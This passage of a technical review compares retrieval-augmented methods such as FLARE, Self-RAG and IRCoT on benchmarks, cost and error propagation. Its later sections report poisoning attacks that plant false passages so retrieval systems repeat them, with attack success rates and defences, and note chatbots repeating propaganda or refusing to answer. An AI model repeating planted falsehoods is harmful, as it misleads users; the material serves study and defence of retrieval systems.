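| FLARE | 37.0 | 33.2 | 26.6 | 61.0 | 26.0 | 83.7 |
| Self-RAG, always searching | 45.2 | 40.6 | 38.0 | 68.0 | 46.0 | 84.0 |
| Self-RAG, with its trigger | 48.8 | 40.6 | 38.2 | 68.0 | 39.8 | 77.1 |

The biographies test hallucination most directly, and neither method beat a single search on them. With Llama 3 8B, Wikipedia did not support 16.3% of the facts after a single search, 17.3% with FLARE and 29.4% with Self-RAG when it always searched. With the 70B model, the figures were 15.2%, 16.3% and 16.0%. FLARE also scored slightly below a single search in a third experiment with GPT-3.5 (83.7 against 84.5). A one-point loss means little, but these answers could run to 300 tokens, long enough for FLARE's later searches to help.

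With Self-RAG's own retrieval trigger, biography scores fell by 3.6 and 6.9 points at the two model sizes, and ASQA scores fell by 8.7 and 6.1. The only clear exception was PopQA with the larger model. These results fit the earlier evidence that Self-RAG did not learn to detect gaps in its knowledge.

FLARE's short-answer scores here are close to those of a single search rather than no search, as expected if FLARE makes its opening search. The two toolkits therefore seem to have tested different procedures under the same name. The results differed again in the comparison of 35 methods described earlier, where FLARE beat a single search on two of the six sets.

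With the 70B model, a single search did slightly better than Self-RAG on biographies, and answering without a search did better on StrategyQA. Zhang and colleagues' table therefore doesn't support their conclusion that Self-RAG significantly outperformed the other methods on all ten benchmarks. The results also depend on the measure. On HotpotQA, Self-RAG's accuracy was 6.8 points higher than that of single retrieval, but its token F1 was 18 points lower (26.0 against 44.0). Its answers must have been much longer, and a longer answer has more chances to include the reference answer. Still, the gains in accuracy on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and ASQA are large and suggest that Self-RAG's training works better on a stronger base model.

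I put less weight on the 8B version of Self-RAG. Without search, it answered 31.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 68.0% for the other 8B model, which had the same base and nearly the same training data. The 70B versions of the two models scored about the same without search (76.6% and 76.4%). Something probably went wrong with the smaller Self-RAG model, either in training or in how the software read its output.

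### Base models, thresholds and prompts

Outside RAGLAB, Self-RAG's older base model puts it at a serious disadvantage. In the FlashRAG experiments, Llama 3 8B answered 55.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly without retrieval, while Self-RAG's Llama 2 model answered 38.2% correctly with it. Much of that gap comes from answer format, but the newer model also contains more factual knowledge.

FLARE has a different problem, because the effect of its confidence threshold, θ, depends on the model. Jiang and colleagues tuned θ for GPT-3.5, and RAGLAB kept the original values of 0.8 for triggering a search and 0.4 for masking without retuning them for Llama 3. If a model puts nearly all its probability on its first choice of token even when it is wrong, that probability will rarely fall below 0.8, and FLARE will hardly ever search. In the DRAGIN experiments, FLARE's number of searches varied widely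 between models.

The prompt matters for both methods, especially FLARE. In the original multi-hop experiments, the prompt contained worked examples with reasoning, so the model wrote several sentences before its answer. Each sentence could trigger a search, and the draft of that sentence could supply a name for the query. When a prompt asks only for the answer, the model doesn't write the sentences FLARE was designed to work on. Most of these comparisons therefore measure FLARE on short answers without visible reasoning, where it can do little to help.

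### The cost of a ten-sentence answer

Suppose both methods write an answer of ten sentences. FLARE writes the first sentence from its opening search. If five of the other nine trigger a search, the model writes four sentences once and five sentences twice:

$$1 + 4 + (5 \times 2) = 15$$

That makes 15 sentence generations and five searches beyond the first. If FLARE uses generated questions instead of masking, it also needs at least five more model calls to write them.

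Self-RAG with five passages per search writes five candidates for the first sentence and keeps two. Each of those two partial answers then has five candidates for every later sentence:

$$5 + 9 \times (2 \times 5) = 95$$

This is an upper limit, reached if every sentence triggers a search. The two partial answers can end in different sentences and so need different queries, which allows up to 19 searches. If only half of the sentences, including the first, trigger a search, the total falls to 55 candidates and nine searches.

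| | Single retrieval | FLARE, five triggers after the first search | Self-RAG, searching every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences generated | 10 | 15 | Up to 95 |
| Searches | 1 | 6 | Up to 19 |
| Rounds of generation that must run in order | 1 | 15 | 10 |

Counting sentences exaggerates the difference in work. The original FLARE generates 64 tokens to get each sentence, so 15 generations produce about 960 tokens. If Self-RAG's sentences average 25 tokens, its 95 sentences total about 2,400 tokens, or 2.5 times as many.

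Model size can reverse the comparison. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so 2,400 tokens from a 7B model take about a quarter as much computation as 960 from a 70B model. This estimate leaves out the computation needed to read the passages, which depends on their length and on how much earlier computation the system can reuse.

FLARE's steps must run one after another because the model can't rewrite a sentence until the search finishes. Self-RAG can write all ten candidates for a sentence at once if the hardware has room for them, so it may finish sooner than FLARE despite doing more work. On a single busy machine, that advantage would largely disappear.

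### Choosing between them

The first constraint is access to the model. FLARE suits a team that can't train a model but can get token probabilities, and whose users ask multi-hop questions that need several sentences of reasoning. The team should choose the threshold on its own questions and count how often FLARE searches, because a bad threshold can stop it from searching at all without anyone noticing. If the provider withholds token probabilities, the team loses the trigger that decides when to search, but it can still search with a draft of every sentence.

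Self-RAG makes more sense for a team that runs its own model and needs a citation for each sentence. The RAGLAB results favour retraining it on a large, recent base model over using the 2023 release, and favour searching every time for long answers. RAGLAB does not report citation scores, so the team would have to check whether the original advantage in citation precision holds with the new model.

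For short questions whose answer is on one page, single retrieval takes less computation than FLARE or Self-RAG and is usually about as accurate. It is also the safer default for long factual text such as biographies, where neither method reduced the share of unsupported facts when all three used the same base model.

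## How repeated retrieval can add errors

Every extra search gives the model more text to read, and some of that text will be irrelevant, misleading or wrong, which can make the answer worse. An error made after one search can also lead to more errors, because it affects what the system looks for next.

### Irrelevant passages can displace a right answer

Llama 2 13B correctly named the actor who plays Jason in the soap opera *General Hospital* when it answered from memory, but got the question wrong after reading a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*. On multi-hop questions, the model used the self-ask format, with a search on the user's question and another after each sub-question. The researchers gave it either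 Google's top result, a low-ranked result (usually about the ninth) or a random passage that belonged to a different question.

The table shows exact match scores for Natural Questions and StrategyQA, and token F1 scores for 2WikiMultihopQA and Bamboogle. Fermi, a set of estimation problems such as how many high fives LeBron James has given, is scored by order of magnitude.

| Test set | No search | Top result | Low-ranked result | Random passage | Random passage, with passages in the worked examples |
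|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 41.0 | 30.2 | 28.2 | 17.2 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 32.0 | 56.0 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 13.7 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 68.0 | 41.4 | 39.5 | 24.7 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 62.1 | 60.4 | 58.4 | 53.4 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 27.4 | 24.0 | 22.1 | 17.2 |

Good passages helped a lot on the first three sets. On StrategyQA, even the top result lowered the score, as searching too often did with FLARE. The most worrying results are in the last column, where random passages lowered scores by 10 to 23 points compared with no search. In those runs, each worked example in the prompt came with a relevant passage, which seems to have taught the model to rely on whatever passage it was given.

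Some of that loss is specific to repeated retrieval. With random passages, the model failed to reach an answer within five steps on 37.0% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions, usually because it kept repeating itself, compared with 0.4% when it had the top results. Unfinished answers score zero on that dataset, so part of the drop reflects missing answers rather than false ones. The researchers also read 240 cases in which a poor passage had apparently turned a right answer into a wrong one, and judged 73% of them to be real errors. On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the passage was a low-ranked result and 37% of the time when it was random, so a passage can apparently cause an error without containing the wrong answer.

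Newer models also lose answers this way, though the cause is harder to isolate. In the chemistry experiments, Mistral Large solved 13.8% of all the questions with the loop but not from memory or with the gold paragraphs. Yet its overall accuracy was only 2.7 points higher with the loop than with the gold paragraphs. Astaraki and colleagues infer from this that, on about 11% of all the questions, the loop failed where the model could have succeeded if given the right evidence at the start. More searching can't fix errors a model makes when it already has the evidence it needs. In *PRISM* (2025), a system built for multi-hop questions, 37% of the mismatched answers on HotpotQA and 53% on MuSiQue came after the retriever had found everything needed.

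One of two remedies that Yoran and colleagues tried was to generate each answer twice, with and without retrieved passages, and keep the version with passages only if a small entailment model found that they supported every intermediate answer. This prevented nearly all the harm from retrieval but also removed most of its benefit. With the top search results, F1 on 2WikiMultihopQA fell from 56.0 to 39.9. Grading passages before the model reads them, as Corrective RAG does, risks the same loss.

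Training worked better. The researchers fine-tuned the model on examples in which the passage was equally likely to be the top result, a low-ranked one or a random one. Afterwards, random passages did almost no harm, and the model still benefited from good ones. On 2WikiMultihopQA it scored 66.9 with top results and 41.6 with random passages, against 42.2 for a model trained and tested without any search. Training used at most 1,000 questions per test set and took at most three and a half hours on one graphics processor. It requires access to the model's weights, and for multi-hop questions a stronger model had to write the example reasoning. Using a larger model instead did not solve the problem. With random passages and the same kind of worked examples, Llama 2 70B fell from 38.4 to 28.8 on Natural Questions. The stronger models in Feng and colleagues' experiments were much less affected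 by irrelevant text, so current systems may need this training less.

### A wrong claim can find its own support

A retriever looks for text that resembles the query, whether or not the query is true. Here is how one mistake could spread on the Versus question:

1. The first search returns the page on the fashion line, which mentions both Gianni Versace and his sister Donatella.
2. The model writes "Donatella Versace founded Versus."
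3. The next query is "How did Donatella Versace die?", and her biography comes top. It describes her work on Versus, which seems to confirm step 2.
4. The biography has no cause of death for her, but it does describe her brother's murder. The model writes "A gunman shot her in Miami" and answers "shot".

The final answer matches the reference exactly, so the usual scoring method would count this as a success even though the chain contains two false statements. A different wrong name could have made the final answer wrong too.

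*HyperProve* (2026) documents a real chain of this kind in a four-hop question. The correct route runs from California to Samuel Brannan, then to Sacramento and Rio Linda. At the second step, the system accepted Francis J. Banfield instead of Brannan. The evidence then led it to New York City, and it answered "New Jersey". Each later passage fitted the previous answer well enough, so a check on the latest step alone could easily miss the error. *THOR* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which steps become more consistent with the mistake as the chain continues.

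A retrieval loop can also get stuck. In a case from *PRO-Step* (2026), a system that had looked for the wrong television network repeated the same futile search four times and then made up an answer. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) notes that the model may also find a name but then omit it from the next sub-question. A sub-question such as "How did the founder die?" doesn't identify the founder, so the retriever has very little information to search with.

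These are single cases. The IRCoT scores in Xie and Sun's experiment with Llama 3.1 8B allow an overall measure of harm. IRCoT uses the last sentence it generated as its search query. The scores are exact match on 500 questions per dataset.

| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | 2Wiki-MultihopQA | HotpotQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 38.2 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 14.8 | 25.8 | 62.6 |
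| IRCoT | 28.6 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 22.8 | 25.2 | 53.6 |
| VOTE-RAG | 37.2 | 61.1 | 38.9 | 28.6 | 29.8 | 61.6 |

Repeated retrieval gained 40 correct answers on 2WikiMultihopQA but lost 48 on Natural Questions. Most Natural Questions items need only one page, so extra retrieval steps mainly add opportunities for error. But exact-match scoring also counts correct answers as wrong when they are wordy, and the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from this rather than from errors that spread from one step to the next.

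The best evidence for a remedy comes from Varshney and colleagues, who checked each claim before anything else depended on it. Their loop left fewer false sentences than its repair rate alone would predict, which suggests that it stopped some errors from spreading. It requires a question, a search and a judgement for each important detail. PRO-Step trains a separate model to score every step, which let the system change course early in the television case. However, using that model's comments to generate more training examples did not help.

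In VOTE-RAG, Xie and Sun's own method, three copies of the model write their queries independently and vote only after the system has pooled the results. No query depends on an earlier claim, so one bad guess can't misdirect the whole search. The method uses six model calls instead of one. On 2WikiMultihopQA it answered 69 more questions correctly than single retrieval, but on Natural Questions it answered five fewer. Voting doesn't help when all the copies make the same mistake, and independent queries can't use a name found only through an earlier search.

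### Sources that disagree or have gone out of date

A model that retrieves conflicting passages has to choose between them using clues such as the source, the date, the number of passages on each side and what it learned in training, because it can't check the facts directly.

Legal questions are hard because old rulings stay in the databases after courts overturn them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed test of legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, found that the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions even though they retrieved legal documents. One answer applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. Those tests are from 2024, but two models from late 2025 still got about a third of their claims wrong on HalluHard's legal questions, even with web search. The two studies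 used different questions and judged answers differently, so their figures don't show a trend.

The most useful controlled tests of conflicting passages come from research on sabotage. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) planted false passages aimed at 100 questions and varied how much correct text the collection contained. GPT-4o-mini read five passages per question. With the original Natural Questions collection, where most questions retrieve only one correct passage among the five, the model gave the planted answer 78% of the time on average across seven kinds of attack. This fell to 18% with a moderate amount of extra correct text and 7% with a large amount, while the share of correct answers rose from 14% to 89%.

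Adding correct sources is therefore the remedy with the best evidence here, but for a breaking story those sources may not exist yet. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, counted 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial in which it asked chatbots about false claims circulating online. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, while others kept repeating the error. Using only reputable outlets doesn't fully solve the problem either. In June 2025, The Telegraph and News.com.au both carried a claim that cargo planes had flown from China into Iran, although the airline, Cargolux, said its tracking data showed that none had entered Iranian airspace. Repeated searches that week would probably have found more reports of the flights.

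The language of the search can also affect accuracy. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 AI tools on ten false pro-China claims. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the sources and systems available in each language. That is plausible, but the models' training text also differs by language, so retrieval may not explain the whole gap.

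### Chatbots, search engines and state propaganda

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (30 August 2026) describes a test of tools people actually use. NPR ran it with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims online.

NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. They also entered the questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and collected the AI summaries that the first three display above their results.

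An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the false story at the start, analysed the claim or its sourcing accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, all six chatbots pointed out the false premise. The search engines' summaries did worse overall. Google's debunked most of the false stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell between the two.

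To compare chatbots with ordinary search results, NPR counted only complete failures. A page of links failed only if every relevant result repeated the false story uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often. The comparison was fairly generous to search engines, because a page passed if it had one sound link, whether or not a reader would have clicked it.

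The results are encouraging for chatbots, but they rest on 15 stories. NPR judged the gist of each answer, not every sentence, so the failure rate is not a hallucination rate. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context. Such context can be of little use. Meta AI, for example, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

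NPR did not record how many searches each tool ran, so its test can't show whether repeated retrieval helped. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did, so what the search returned may have affected the outcome. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again "usually" produces a better answer, though this is based on one expert's experience rather than a measurement.

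A chatbot can also fail to debunk a claim by not answering. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often refused to answer.

### Planted text

Some people publish false text specifically so that AI systems will find it. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported on the Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin operation that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard found at the time that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's arguments a third of the time.

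Zhang and colleagues also ran their attacks against several retrieval loops. The table shows results on Natural Questions, averaged over the same seven attacks. The first figure in each cell is the share of questions on which the system gave the planted answer, and the second is the share it answered correctly. RQ-RAG is a loop whose model has learned to refine its own queries.

| Method | Original collection | More correct text | Much more correct text |
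|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 78% / 14% | 18% / 69% | 7% / 89% |
| IRCoT | 77% / 14% | 16% / 71% | 6% / 87% |
| RQ-RAG | 65% / 22% | 14% / 81% | 4% / 93% |
| FLARE | 7% / 66% | 2% / 72% | <1% / 76% |

IRCoT did no better or worse than a single search. FLARE looks extremely resistant to misleading text, which the researchers attribute to its skipping retrieval when the model seems confident. They built their systems with FlashRAG, whose version of FLARE seems to answer mostly from memory, as discussed in the previous section. A system that rarely retrieves text is hard to mislead with false text, but it also gains little from correct text. FLARE was the least accurate of the four systems when plenty of correct text was available. Its result supports searching less, but provides little evidence about the value of searching repeatedly.

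More searches can raise exposure. If each search independently has a probability *p* of returning planted text, the probability that a loop of *k* searches meets some is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each search has a 5% chance of returning planted text, five searches have a 23% chance of returning it at least once. The extra searches also allow cross-checking, but only if the collection contains correct text on the same point, the later queries retrieve it, and the model still has both versions in its context when it decides. A loop that builds its next query from the planted claim will not retrieve the correct text. A loop that discards earlier passages, as the original FLARE does, may not have both versions in context.

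The benchmark results support the first of these conditions. In the original collection, most attacks worked about equally well however many passages the model received. In the enriched collections, additional passages brought in more planted text but also more correct text, so for most attacks the planted answer did not become more common.

Rewording the query may also help. In a separate test, the system rewrote each question using the earlier turns of a conversation, and the average success rate of the seven attacks with GPT-4o-mini fell to 32%. The system still answered only half of the questions correctly. The planted text also targeted the original wording, so text written to anticipate rewording might succeed more often. All the results for loops come from Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough to answer a question, so the benchmark doesn't test how planted text affects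 a real multi-hop chain.

The researchers tested defences only on single retrieval. The next table averages the same seven attacks and adds the most enriched version of SQuAD, which contains plenty of correct text. The figures again show planted answers first, then correct answers.

| Defence | What it does | Natural Questions, original | SQuAD, much more correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78% / 14% | 7% / 89% |
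| Perplexity filter | Removes oddly worded passages | 78% / 14% | 7% / 88% |
| InstructRAG | Has the model explain how the passages bear on the question | 50% / 45% | 5% / 94% |
| AstuteRAG | Weighs passages against the model's own memory | 52% / 40% | 5% / 89% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately, then combines | 27% / 43% | 3% / 77% |
| TrustRAG | Filters suspicious passages, then checks against memory | 4% / 71% | 5% / 53% |

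TrustRAG has the best evidence when correct text is scarce, where it performs far better than the alternatives. In the enriched SQuAD collection, however, it lowered accuracy from 89% to 53% while preventing very few planted answers. Its filter wrongly removed between 84% and 100% of the genuine passages in those tests, probably because it treats closely similar passages as a warning sign, and genuine sources that agree also resemble one another. InstructRAG offers much weaker protection but did not reduce accuracy in either collection, so it is the safer choice for a collection that is mostly reliable.
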